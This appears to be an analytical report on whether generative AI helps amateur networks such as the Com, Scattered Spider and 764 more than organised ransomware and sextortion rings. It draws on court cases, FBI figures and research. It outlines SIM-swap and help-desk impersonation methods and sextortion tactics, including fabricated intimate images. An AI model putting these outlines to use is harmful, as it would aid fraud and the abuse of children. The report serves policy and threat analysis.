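# Whether generative AI favours amateur criminal networks over organised crime

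## Amateur networks, organised groups and what "uplift" means

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request. Criminals use it much as other people do, to write messages, translate, program and imitate voices. People disagree about which criminals gain most from it. It may mainly help amateurs, often teenagers, who meet in chat groups and have never properly learned criminal skills. Or it may mainly help established criminal enterprises, which already have money, staff and ways to launder the proceeds, and can use a new tool immediately. Developers need to know which view is closer to the truth when they decide how to release a model and what misuse to watch for. The question is hard to settle partly because people use both "amateur" and "helps more" in several senses.

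### The Com

Many of the amateurs in this debate come from the Com, short for "the community", a mostly English-speaking network of chat groups on services such as Telegram and Discord. The journalist Brian Krebs (2024), in *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and ‘The Com’*, described it as "a kind of distributed cybercriminal social network that facilitates instant collaboration". Members also use it to boast and to belittle rivals.

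Flashpoint (2026), a company that sells intelligence on criminal groups, dates the Com to the early 2010s. Allison Nixon, chief research officer of the investigations firm Unit 221B, has tracked English-speaking cybercrime for more than a decade and puts the turning point in 2018. According to CyberScoop's *Internet infamy drives The Com's crime sprees*, she told a conference in June 2025 that Bitcoin had risen twelve-fold in 2017, and that tricks from "a scene of petty thieves" suddenly made a great deal of money. One was the SIM swap, in which an offender gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the offender controls. Nixon dates the group's violence and sextortion, meaning blackmail with real or fabricated intimate images, from 2021.

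The FBI estimated in a July 2025 public notice that thousands of people identify as current or recent members of The Com, typically aged between 11 and 25. In CyberScoop's *FBI alerts tie together threats of cybercrime, physical violence from The Com*, Nixon described a "population explosion", but she said that most of the children who drift in later leave and that most of those who stay remain low risk. She puts the number who commit the most violent crimes in the hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand.

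New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime* describes the usual way into youth cybercrime. A teenager asks in a gaming forum how to modify something, or a recruiter approaches them. The conversation moves to private messages, where people share small scripts and links, sometimes without saying what they do. The newcomer then gets errands that need almost no skill. Those who prove responsive, or whom a member vouches for, join a semi-private group, where active recruits settle into technical work, deceiving victims or finding more recruits. New America, a Washington think tank, based this on watching forums and talking to people aged 18 to 30 on four continents. It doesn't say how many interviews it held, so the sequence is best read as a sketch of a common path. In the later steps, vouching and reliability matter more than technical ability, and a chatbot can't vouch for a newcomer even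 if it can write their script.

Nixon says many recruits join these networks because they have made "a rational financial decision" to choose fraud over badly paid entry-level work. She also points to teenagers with no friends offline. Recruiters seek out minors, and the FBI says some do so because they mistakenly believe the American justice system cannot pursue juveniles.

The FBI divides the Com into three overlapping parts:

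- **Hacker Com** steals cryptocurrency, breaks into company networks and sells technical services. In a separate notice on this part, the FBI called its members "technically sophisticated" and tied some of them to ransomware groups.
- **In Real Life Com**, or IRL Com, sells violence. It grew out of the SIM-swapping scene and its feuds, and the FBI found subgroups advertising shootings, kidnappings and assaults with a price for each. They also sell swatting, a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home.
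- **Extortion Com** blackmails and coerces children. The network called 764 is its best-known name.

The extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino arrived at nearly the same division in *The Pillars of the Com Network*. He compares the groups to tables in a school cafeteria, where people cluster by "clout" and move about. A member with no interest in extorting children may still sell a swatting to someone who extorts them. The FBI also reports that some members use money from hacking to take part in Extortion Com.

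### Professional ransomware groups

The organised groups are older and more businesslike. MacColl and Lyne (2025), in *Local hackers and Russian-speaking cyber criminals stretching UK responses*, describe mostly Russian-speaking criminals who started in credit-card fraud, moved on to banking malware and from 2020 turned to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They choose targets opportunistically to maximise profit. They account for more attacks than the young English speakers and generally have better technical skills.

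MacColl and Lyne use Scattered Spider, a Com offshoot known for breaking into companies' systems, as a contrasting example. Its members are native English speakers who know how people talk in British and American workplaces, and they rely on this to deceive staff. They carry out fewer attacks, but these often attract more attention, and many members care more about prestige than profit.

Sources differ on what motivates Com members. Nixon, too, puts notoriety first, while the FBI calls cryptocurrency theft the primary motivator for many of them. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the FBI also found that members of Hacker Com rank one another by skill and account balance and share their screens to show off what they have stolen, so a large theft itself earns them prestige.

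The two sides differ most in how easily police can reach them. Com members tend to live in countries where officers can search their homes and arrest them. Against the Russian-speaking groups, Western agencies rely more on sanctions, infiltrating servers and damaging the groups' reputations. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes a managed market in which the Russian state protects criminals according to their political value, giving up expendable ones and shielding the ransomware networks useful to it.

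Amateurs and organised groups also work together. Krebs counts the September 2023 attack on the MGM casinos in Las Vegas as the first known time that young American and British hackers joined forces with a Russian ransomware gang. MacColl and Lyne mention reported links to another such gang, DragonForce, and worry about combining the young hackers' skill at deception with the gangs' software. These partnerships make the effect of AI harder to measure, because an amateur who can borrow a professional's malware has less need of a model that writes it.

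### Four properties that tend to travel together

Descriptions of the Com often conflate "amateur", "young", "loosely organised" and "low-skill", but a person or group can have any of these properties without the others.

"Amateur" offenders lack an established criminal business with capital and a regular way to launder money. "Young" refers to age, which affects what courts can do more than what the offender can do. New America gives the average age at arrest for cybercrime in the United States as 19, against 37 for crime in general, so youth hardly sets the Com apart from other online offenders. "Low-skill" depends on the task. A teenager who could not write ransomware may be very persuasive on the phone, and the FBI describes Hacker Com as skilled.

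Criminal networks vary in how loosely they are organised. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, once argued from an FBI official's figure of about 1,000 people that Scattered Spider was less a group than a community, "more like Hollywood rather than Sony Pictures", whose members team up for particular projects. It later moved away from that view. In IRL Com, the FBI found leaders who punish disobedience by swatting the member or the member's family, which is a crude form of command. Professional criminals can also be loosely organised. Under ransomware-as-a-service, developers rent their software to outsiders who carry out the attacks.

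An *amateur network* is a shifting set of people who meet online and offend together without fixed roles, command or payroll. An *organised group* is a lasting criminal enterprise with division of labour, capital and established ways to launder money. Neither definition depends on age or skill. A *novice* is a person of any age without training or a track record in the task at hand. These distinctions matter because AI can supply a missing skill and may do some of the work of missing colleagues, but it does not change an offender's age or, by itself, provide a trusted money launderer.

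### Uplift and its baseline

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the best tools they would otherwise have used. The *baseline* is what the same person could do without the model, using search engines, ready-made tools and help from others. If a teenager commits a crime using a program written by a chatbot, but could have got the same program free from a forum, the chatbot gave little uplift.

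Members of the Com have a high baseline because they can ask experienced acquaintances for help and use *crime-as-a-service*, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools, access and support. New America asserts that AI has "radically lowered" the barriers to cybercrime, yet its own account attributes much of this to rented tools. One of its examples is Lapsus$, a crew that included teenagers and broke into Microsoft and Nvidia in 2022 without a public chatbot, before ChatGPT was released that November. A claim about uplift has to subtract what people could already do without AI, which New America does not attempt. Controlled experiments do this by giving some participants a model and others only the usual tools.

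Two people with the same skill can therefore get different uplift from the same model. A novice with nobody to ask can do less without the model than a novice inside the Com, and so has more to gain. An organised group can do more without it than either, because it can pay a programmer. *Relative uplift* is the uplift of one kind of actor compared with another, here amateurs compared with organised groups.

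### Three stages of a profitable crime

To profit from a computer crime, an offender has to break into a system, extort the victim or sell the stolen data or access, and then cash out (turn the proceeds into money they can spend) without being arrested.

Crude methods can partly work at the second stage. Krebs on Security reported in February 2026 that Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, a crew that demands ransoms for stolen data, harasses, threatens and even swats executives and their families to get paid.

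The third stage has gone worse for young offenders. According to the US Department of Justice, victims paid more than $115 million to Thalha Jubair and his associates. Jubair, a Briton, was 19 when prosecutors charged him in 2025. In July 2024 investigators seized a server that he allegedly controlled, along with cryptocurrency then worth about $36 million. Zetter Zero Day's *Tracking Peter Stokes and The Com* describes how Stokes, another alleged member of Scattered Spider, posted what looked like his school homework, with his full name in the corner, to an account he also used to discuss a break-in. Someone had connected his name to his alias by March 2023, and he was arrested in April 2026, aged 19.

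Those three years show that an offender can do a lot of damage before failing at the third stage. It is unclear how much arrests deter other offenders. Nixon said in 2025 that crackdowns were very effective and that groups calmed down after them. She was gloomier in the 2026 interview with Zetter Zero Day, saying that some offenders return to crime as soon as they get bail and learn from the evidence against them how to avoid being caught again. In *Jamie MacColl responds to the charging of two suspects*, MacColl said young English-speaking hackers had so far been "largely undeterrable".

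A small calculation shows why the stages matter. **All the figures in it are invented.** Let the chance of a profitable crime be the product

*P* = *g* × *e* × *c*,

where *g* is the chance of getting in, *e* the chance of extorting or selling once in, and *c* the chance of cashing out without arrest after that. Suppose AI improves only the first stage.

| | Getting in (*g*) | Extorting or selling (*e*) | Cashing out (*c*) | Whole crime (*P*) |
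|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, baseline | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Novice, with AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Organised group, baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Organised group, with AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The novice's chance of success rises tenfold and the group's only 1.6-fold, yet the group gains 12 percentage points per attempt and the novice 2.25. The group gains more because it is better at the later stages. The novice's chance of getting in improves by more (0.45 against 0.3), but only 5 per cent of a novice's break-ins end in spendable money, against 40 per cent of the group's. Even a novice who always got in would succeed only one time in twenty. If AI also raised the novice's chance at the second stage to 0.5, the chance of completing the whole crime would rise to 0.125, more than half of what the group managed without AI. The size of the novice's gain therefore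 depends heavily on which stages AI improves.

The comparison also depends on the number of offenders. If 1,000 novices and 50 groups each make one attempt, AI raises the number of profitable crimes from 2.5 to 25 for novices and from 10 to 16 for groups. Novices add 22.5 crimes and groups add 6. With fewer than about 267 novices to the 50 groups, the groups would add more. This calculation holds the numbers of offenders and attempts fixed, but in practice AI might draw in new novices or let everyone try more often.

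"Disproportionately" can therefore mean at least three things: the gain as a multiple of each actor's starting point, the gain per attempt, or the number of crimes added across everyone. In this example, amateurs gain more by the first and third measures and organised groups by the second, even though the facts are the same. Reports of teenagers doing things they could never have done before are usually about the first.

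None of the three measures captures harm. If a group's crime costs its victims more than 3.75 times as much as a novice's, the groups' 6 extra crimes cost more in total than the novices' 22.5. But counting only profitable crimes leaves out much of the damage novices do. In the example, break-ins by novices rise from 50 to 500, and 475 of those 500 yield no usable money but still leave the victim with a network to repair. An offender who wants notoriety more than money may not mind, because the crime can be complete at the first stage, where the novice gains more than the organised group on all three measures.

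## SIM swaps and help-desk break-ins: the Scattered Spider record

Many online services ask for a password, then text a code to the customer's phone to confirm the login. Phone companies can move a number to a different SIM card for customers who lose or replace their phones. In a SIM swap, an offender gets the victim's number moved to a SIM card the offender controls, so the victim's phone loses its connection and the codes go to the offender. Many services also let people reset a forgotten password by phone, so one stolen number can give the offender access to the victim's email, bank and cryptocurrency accounts.

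The offender only has to get past an employee who can change a customer's record, not break any software. Some offenders call posing as the customer and say they have lost their phone, while others bribe employees. In 2019 American prosecutors accused two former AT&T contract workers and a former Verizon employee of taking bribes from a SIM-swapping ring in return for customers' private information. By 2022 some groups were stealing employees' logins instead. Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, describes three groups that tricked T-Mobile staff into giving up their passwords and then sold swaps of any T-Mobile number. Together they got into the company's network more than 100 times in the second half of 2022. Their buyers needed money and a contact but no skill, so the baseline for judging what generative AI adds is high.

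### Convicted SIM swappers

Some SIM swappers started young. One of those who took $23.8 million in cryptocurrency from an American investor in 2018 was 15 at the time. He avoided prison and agreed to pay back $22 million.

Noah Urban of Florida was 17 or 18 when he and others stole from at least 59 people between August 2022 and March 2023. The victims lost more than $13 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Palm Coast Hacker Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison* (2025). Investigators found about $4.8 million of it still on his devices, so he had been much more successful at stealing the money than at cashing it out.

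Urban worked with Tyler Buchanan, a Scot now aged 24, whose plea agreement shows how corporate break-ins led to SIM swaps. According to the US Department of Justice's *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies*, the group sent companies' employees hundreds of text messages with links to fake login pages. The stolen passwords arrived in a Telegram channel that Buchanan helped run. At this point the group broke into companies mainly to find individuals to rob. It used the passwords to copy company data, searched the data for people who owned cryptocurrency, and then swapped those people's SIMs.

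Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, reports that Buchanan, the last of five defendants to be sentenced, received six years in November 2026. Three of the others, now aged 22 to 27, received between 24 and 45 months.

### From the phone company to the help desk

A company's IT help desk does for employees roughly what a carrier's support line does for customers. Someone calls to say they are locked out, and the person who answers can reset their password or change the device that receives their login codes. Anyone who has learned to talk a carrier into moving a phone number has already practised most of that conversation. Krebs writes that recruiters found many of Scattered Spider's core members on Roblox and Minecraft in their early teens, and that they had been practising persuasion for years.

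The casino company MGM Resorts became the best-known victim in September 2023. The group found an MGM employee online, and a caller posing as that employee persuaded the help desk to grant access. The ransomware came from ALPHV, a gang that rents its software to others. Martin puts MGM's loss at an estimated $100 million. Caesars, a rival, paid $15 million around the same time, half of what its attackers demanded, though accounts differ on whether Scattered Spider was responsible.

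American prosecutors say the same method paid very well elsewhere. *London teenager orchestrated ‘help desk’ extortion scheme against 47 U.S. companies* (Gerut, 2025) reports that two financial firms paid $25 million and $36.2 million in 2023, more than half of the $115 million that prosecutors attribute to Jubair and his associates. According to the complaint, Jubair also talked the US federal courts' help desk into resetting a password in January 2025, took over a magistrate judge's account, and searched the inbox for "subpoena" and "scattered spider". These claims remain allegations.

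The US Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that Jubair moved about $8.4 million of one victim's cryptocurrency to another wallet while officers were seizing his server in July 2024. If that is right, he was quick and competent at handling stolen money, though the police still seized far more than he moved.

### Transport for London

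The attack on Transport for London (TfL) began on 31 August 2024, when Owen Flowers had recently turned 17 and Jubair was 18. According to Graphic Online's *Teen hackers who live streamed cyber-attack on TfL jailed*, they tricked a help-desk worker into resetting the password of an employee they were impersonating. They streamed the 16-hour attack online and looked up London celebrities in the customer database.

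The sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) describe intrusions over four days that combined deception with "sophisticated software". The intrusions ended only when Transport for London (TfL) cut off all remote access and disconnected its computers from the internet. Trains and buses kept running, but the National Crime Agency (NCA) counted 148 systems out of action, and all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. The NCA puts TfL's loss at £29 million, while the judge put it at about £25 million, excluding the cost of guarding against similar attacks. CTV News' *UK court jails young hackers for London transport cyberattack* estimates that the pair reached the details of around seven million customers, while Graphic Online puts the number at as many as ten million.

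Prosecutors also suggested that closing the transport network could have cost up to £56 billion. The judge called this "highly speculative", since the closure neither happened nor was intended. The figure therefore doesn't belong in estimates of what teenagers can do.

The judge found that the two had acted mainly from "selfish bravado". No official account mentions a ransom payment from TfL. Measured by profit, the attack therefore counts as a failure, although it cost TfL, a public body, tens of millions of pounds.

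Both men pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the first day of a trial due to last six weeks (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). On 16 July each received a sentence of five years and six months. The judge started from six years for both, reduced Flowers's sentence for his age, increased Jubair's for his record, and took about 15 per cent off each for the guilty pleas. Flowers's total includes ten months for attacks on two American healthcare providers, which he was carrying out when police walked in on him on 6 September 2024. He acknowledged in a chat that locking the systems "might kill some 90yr old on life support" (Crown Prosecution Service, *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*).

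The police already knew both of them well. In October 2023 officers had given Flowers a cease-and-desist notice over hoax emergency calls. They had also offered him a programme meant to steer young hackers towards legal work, which he declined. When he attacked TfL he was on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies. Krebs's sources connect him to the MGM attack, but he has not been convicted of it.

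Police first arrested Jubair at 14. He had 22 previous convictions and was still serving a youth rehabilitation order, which Graphic Online links to his part in Lapsus$. His lawyers said older criminals had groomed him. In leaked Lapsus$ chats, a member whom Krebs identifies as Jubair asked the leader to keep T-Mobile's logo out of shared images, because his parents knew about an earlier arrest for SIM swapping and would guess what he was doing. While in prison awaiting trial, both men obtained phones and discussed further attacks.

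Neither Flowers nor Jubair was a novice by the time of the TfL attack. The judge credited Flowers with "very sophisticated knowledge" of hacking, and Jubair had been dealing with criminals online since he was 13. Their case is good evidence of how much harm young people in a loose network can do without any obvious help from AI, but it shows little about what AI does for someone who starts with no skill.

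### The retailers and the attacks since

In April 2025 hackers broke into the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Marks & Spencer told investors it expected the attack to cut operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings, and Co-op later put its lost sales at £206 million. Police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 that July. Krebs's sources said that Flowers and Jubair were among them, though their guilty pleas a year later do not cover the retail attacks.

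ITPro's *Scattered Spider evolved massively in 2025* traces the group's move from retailers to insurers in May and June and then to airlines. The way it first gained access hardly changed. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Information Age's *Did the Qantas hackers use AI voice deepfakes*, saw phone calls to help desks in almost all of the group's 2025 incidents.

Many break-ins earned nothing. The US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*, which covers the case against Peter Stokes, describes a jewellery retailer that faced a demand for about $8 million in May 2025. Its security staff removed the intruders and it paid no ransom, but it still lost at least $2 million. CyberScoop's *Alleged longstanding member of Scattered Spider extradited to US* reports that Microsoft had given Stokes's name to the authorities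 in October 2024, when he was still a minor, and that authorities usually wait until known offenders are adults before arresting them. He was therefore still free when the retailer was attacked seven months later.

The NCA says its action against Flowers and Jubair "effectively halted" the group, and that Microsoft agrees the arrests did real damage. The NCA accepts that others may keep using the name. Security companies still see a lot of activity. Silent Push's *Special Alert* (2026), updated that June, describes a campaign against more than 100 large organisations by an alliance of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, a data-theft crew. On the day of the sentencing, Bridewell's *From a Fake IT Ticket to Scattered Spider* (2026) traced a fraudulent phone call to more than 100 related web domains and attributed them to Scattered Spider or a close affiliate. Both companies sell protection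 against such attacks, so they have some interest in the threat persisting. But because people in this network swap crews so easily, arresting two leading members can end their own operation while others keep using the method.

### Voice cloning and scripts

There is little evidence that Scattered Spider has relied on voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, although it looks like an obvious tool for these crimes.

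The clearest account of AI use in these circles comes from Arda Büyükkaya, an analyst at the security firm EclecticIQ, who reports that affiliates of ShinyHunters used commercial AI voice-call services to automate large numbers of deceptive calls and drew on Scattered Spider's network of affiliates. These services hold a conversation in a synthetic voice that need not imitate a particular person, so the finding is more about automation than voice cloning.

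The main suspected case of voice cloning is the 2025 breach at the airline Qantas, which lost data on nearly six million customers. Digital Watch's *Experts link Qantas data breach to AI voice impersonation* reports that researchers thought a cloned voice might have deceived call-centre staff in Manila, but the airline has not confirmed this. A former FBI agent said that deceptive phone calls matched Scattered Spider's usual methods, but that would be equally true of calls made without a cloned voice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Feds warn of AI voice spoofing in healthcare* covers an American government notice on the group, but the usual first moves it lists are fraudulent texts, phone calls and SIM swaps, all of which work without AI.

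Other evidence suggests that the attacks rely on people. Silent Push calls the 2026 campaign "human-led" and contrasts it with automated attacks. hacker4hub's *SLH Recruits Women for IT Help Desk Vishing Attacks* (2026) says the same alliance was offering women $500 to $1,000 a call, apparently because help-desk staff had learned to be wary of young men. The source is an anonymous blog repeating a finding by the security firm Dataminr, so it deserves limited weight. If the report is accurate, the group was still paying women to make calls when software could produce a woman's voice for very little money.

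The judge, the prosecutors and the NCA do not mention AI in their published accounts of the TfL attack, but this doesn't prove that the pair never used it. The prosecution had to show who got in and what damage followed, and didn't need to establish how the callers prepared. The judge also chose to leave out "unnecessary detail". Investigators would have trouble spotting an AI-written script because the caller reads it aloud.

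AI would probably have added little to Scattered Spider's help-desk calls themselves. *Ex-NSA bad-guy hunter listened to Scattered Spider’s fake help-desk calls* (Dissent, 2025) quotes Jon DiMaggio, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, on a recorded call to a large American retailer: "Those guys are good". Help-desk workers at a big company have usually never spoken to the employee being impersonated, so a cloned voice is little more convincing than any other fluent, confident one. Cloning should matter more when the victim knows the person being impersonated, such as their boss.

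A model could have helped more once the callers were inside, by explaining unfamiliar systems or sorting stolen files. That would have saved Flowers and Jubair time, and it might have let a good talker with no technical knowledge work without a partner. But AI agents able to do much of this work unaided arrived only after the MGM and TfL attacks.

Generative AI could also let these groups attack more often. The American complaint against Jubair alleges that he and his associates carried out about 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, or roughly three a month. If a shortage of people willing and able to make the calls was limiting them, automated calling would remove that limit.

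Software that speaks fluent, unaccented English would give the Russian-speaking gangs a skill that the teenagers already have. Voice AI may therefore help organised groups more in this type of crime, though no one has measured this. It would also help English speakers who are shy or inexperienced.

### SIM-swap complaints since 2021

The FBI's yearly totals of reported SIM swaps have fallen, although they might be expected to rise if AI had made SIM swapping much easier.

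| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,600 | $68 million |
| 2022 | 2,026 | $73 million |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $49 million |
| 2024 | 982 | $26 million |
| 2025 | 971 | $17 million |

Reported SIM-swap losses rose most steeply before the public had chatbots. Victims reported $12 million in losses for 2018 to 2020 combined and more than five times as much in 2021 alone. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, complaints fell by almost half. The average loss per complaint has also fallen, from about $42,000 in 2021 to about $18,000 in 2025, the latest year covered by the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses from all cybercrime rose by about a quarter in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026).

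These figures make it unlikely that AI set off a large wave of SIM swaps against American consumers. They don't rule out that AI helped SIM swappers, because several other things changed over the same years.

Carriers made swaps harder. In 2020 Verizon began letting customers lock their numbers. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, adopted rules requiring carriers to verify customers securely before moving a number and to notify them of any request, though it later postponed the compliance date. Most of the 2023 drop happened before those rules existed, so they can't explain it, but carriers' own measures might.

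Offenders also moved to richer targets. When a former SIM swapper breaks into a company and demands a ransom, any complaint is recorded as ransomware, extortion or a data breach. TfL's £29 million loss is more than twice what all American SIM-swap victims reported for 2025. A fall in SIM swaps could therefore mean that the most capable offenders had turned to more profitable crimes.

SIM-swap totals are small enough for a few offenders to shift them. Urban's victims lost over $13 million in eight months, a noticeable part of the national total, and police arrested him in January 2024. Many victims never report the crime, and others may report identity theft instead, a category with 31,675 complaints in 2025. If the share of victims who report SIM swaps changed from year to year, the trend could partly reflect that change.

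In Britain, by contrast, the fraud-prevention body Cifas recorded 2,760 unauthorised SIM swaps in 2024, more than ten times as many as in 2023, and a further 38 per cent rise in 2025. Cifas counts cases filed by its member organisations, whereas the FBI counts complaints from the public, which may explain some of the difference. But offenders in both countries had the same chatbots, so AI alone can't explain why recorded cases fell in one and rose steeply in the other.

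## Sextortion by teenage networks and by organised fraud rings

Amateur networks and organised fraudsters both commit sextortion, so it allows a more direct comparison than corporate break-ins do. Fraud rings want a quick payment, so a threat has to work only once. Groups such as 764, in the part of the Com that blackmails children, want obedience and the standing that members gain by showing it to one another, so they try to control a victim for a long time. Generative AI looks much better suited to extracting a quick payment than to keeping that control.

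### 764 and its prosecutions

Bradley Cadenhead dropped out of school in Stephenville, Texas, at 15 and learned how to blackmail children on a Discord server run by an older group, CVLT. In 2021 he founded his own group and named it 764, after the first three digits of the town's postcode. Discord usually banned his accounts within about a day, and he opened new ones. Police arrested him that August, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to 80 years in prison for possessing abuse images of children. His arrest came about a year before free image generators became widely available and 15 months before ChatGPT was released, so the group developed its original method without either.

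The method remained in use after his arrest, partly because members write it down. *Networks of Harm* (2025), by extremism researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, draws on guides that circulate inside the network. The paper describes a shifting set of splinter groups, with at least 50 arrests since 2021 and Telegram groups of up to 15,000 users. Many approaches to victims are crude, so members compensate by contacting a lot of people. According to one guide, only about one target in 50 will become a long-term victim. Some victims later abuse others, because their abusers force them to or because abuse has come to seem normal, and the network gains new offenders without paying anyone.

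Some members specialise. Otto (2026), in *British man sentenced to more than 14 years*, reports on Beau-Jack Mensforth of Sunderland, aged 20, whose main job was recruiting leaders who would then learn how to extort girls. Mensforth pleaded guilty to 17 charges, including taking part in the activities of an organised crime group, and a court sentenced him to 14 and a half years in November 2026. His group had recruiters and trainers, which is more division of labour than the word "amateur" suggests, but Otto doesn't mention any income from it.

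Justin Swaddle, another Briton, abused 117 victims in several countries while he was still a minor. He received a two-year sentence in August 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK man tied to The Com sentenced for abusing 117 victims*. An operations manager at the National Crime Agency said Swaddle did it "purely to gain popularity with his peers online".

A 17-year-old from Maine was the first child a US federal court found responsible for crimes connected to 764. The offences included conspiracy to exploit a child, cyberstalking, threats and identity theft (Kapko, 2026, *Jail time for Maine child in 764 marks turning point*). The judge ordered detention followed by supervision, but officials have not disclosed for how long. Allison Nixon of Unit 221B told Kapko that the earlier reluctance to charge minors had encouraged members to do as much harm as possible before turning 18.

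The FBI is investigating more than 500 people in connection with 764 and its offshoots. *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, cites an FBI letter of March 2026 that warned of a sharp increase in the network's activity. AI tools improved greatly over the same period, but public awareness of 764 and police interest in it also grew, and both would bring more cases to light even if the number of offenders stayed the same.

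### Signs of AI use in these groups

Neither Otto's account of the Mensforth case nor Kapko's of the Maine case mentions AI. As with the TfL attack, this is only weak evidence that the offenders did not use it. British prosecutors charge people with making indecent images of children whether or not software generated the images, so the charges may not show whether AI was used. American law also restricts what officials can disclose about a juvenile. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue provides stronger evidence, because its researchers describe the network's tactics at length from the members' own guides and channels and do not include AI among them.

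More recent research has found AI tools on sale in these circles. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes sellers, active among both cybercriminals and violent extremists, who offer AI-assisted services for swatting, producing abuse images and doxxing (finding and publishing someone's private details). One Com channel announced a "partnership" with a tool that was still in development. The makers of another tool promised to "dox in seconds", and an earlier version of their website listed the administrator of a sextortion channel as a contact. Sellers attract users with giveaways and free access.

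Neves argues that people who belong to both groups are passing AI skills from the cybercriminals to the extremists, who are well behind in using them. That is plausible, but advertisements show what sellers hope to sell, and criminal sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Neves doesn't connect any of the advertised tools to a particular victim.

If the tools work, the ones for doxxing probably matter most. Mensforth's group threatened to expose girls' images, release their personal information and send armed police to their homes. The last two threats depend on knowing who the victim is and where she lives, and software that finds this would save a blackmailer hours of searching.

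### Sextortion for money

In financial sextortion the offender usually poses as a girl, persuades a boy to send an intimate picture and then demands money. The rings best known for it are in West Africa. Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, brothers from Lagos in Nigeria, blackmailed a 17-year-old in Michigan, who killed himself in March 2022. They had more than 100 other victims. An American court sentenced each brother to 17 and a half years in prison in September 2024.

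American prosecutors have also charged five men in the United States with laundering the proceeds of such schemes. The men allegedly collected the victims' payments, kept about a fifth and sent the rest to a contact in Nigeria as bitcoin. Com members have often been bad at collecting and moving money, whereas a blackmailer in Lagos could rely on people in the victim's own country to do it for a fixed cut.

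Even so, the word "ring" can overstate how organised these offenders are. Many are "Yahoo Boys", West African fraudsters who share scripts and methods but have no common leadership. Their main difference from 764 is that they have an established trade, with regular ways to get paid.

Between October 2021 and March 2023, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors. The reports involved at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, at least 20 of whom took their own lives. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so this crime, too, was already widespread without generative AI. *A web of deceit* (2024), by the international child-protection body WeProtect Global Alliance, warns that there is "no definitive data source" for financial sextortion.

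The Network Contagion Research Institute (2024), an American group that studies online threats, described offenders "bombing" schools and youth sports teams with fake accounts, and found that "a fraction" of large-scale operations were already using generative AI against minors. Image and voice tools have become far better and cheaper since that report in January 2024, so the share has probably grown, although nobody seems to have measured it again.

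Offenders can also seek both money and long-term control over victims. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, recounts how a collective led by two university students exposed a network of Telegram rooms in 2019. The network's operators, who did not need an image generator either, coerced victims into producing increasingly extreme material, much as 764 does, but they used free rooms to draw viewers into paid ones.

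### What image generators change

Financial sextortion used to depend on persuading the victim to send an intimate picture. With an image generator, the offender can fabricate one from an ordinary photograph on a social media page and threaten to send it to the victim's family, so people who have never sent an intimate picture can now be blackmailed too. In June 2023 the FBI warned that more victims were reporting threats based on fabricated images.

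Photo-editing software could already produce such fakes, but making a convincing one took skill and time. Generative AI therefore mostly adds speed and realism. This matters most to offenders who contact very large numbers of people, because they could not spend an hour on each victim.

A fake is in some ways a weaker threat than a real picture, because the victim knows that it is false and may refuse to pay. As people get used to fakes, victims can also deny that a real picture is genuine. The YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), written for lawyers who represent children, reports that suspects have also begun to claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. But a 14-year-old may still fear that classmates will believe a fake, and a ring that threatens thousands of people can profit even if nearly all of them ignore it.

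### Counting images, reports and victims

Most of the statistics on AI-made abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. The charity also helps run Report Remove, a service where under-18s can report intimate images of themselves. The foundation's figures count several different things.

| What is counted | Period | Number |
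|---|---|---|
| AI-made images and videos showing realistic child abuse | 2025 | 8,029 |
| AI-made abuse videos | 2024 | 13 |
| AI-made abuse videos | 2025 | 3,443 |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | 2025 | 397 |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | January to June 2026 | 420 |
| Children's reports of sextortion | 2025 | 394 |

The first three rows come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). They are counts of files, so one prolific offender can raise them greatly. AI-made material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the charity handles. The number of videos did rise, but the often-quoted increase of more than 26,000 per cent is so large mainly because there were so few in 2024.

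The number of reports and the number of images can also grow at very different rates. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* gives a 154 per cent rise in reports in 2025, when the number of AI-made images rose by only 14 per cent. According to October 2026 headlines in the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, analysts found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and children's reports of sextortion had also passed the previous year's total.

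CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives the figures for suspected fakes, which include images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery*, a notice on the same data, adds that by the end of June 2026 analysts had confirmed illegal abuse imagery in 268 reports involving suspected fakes.

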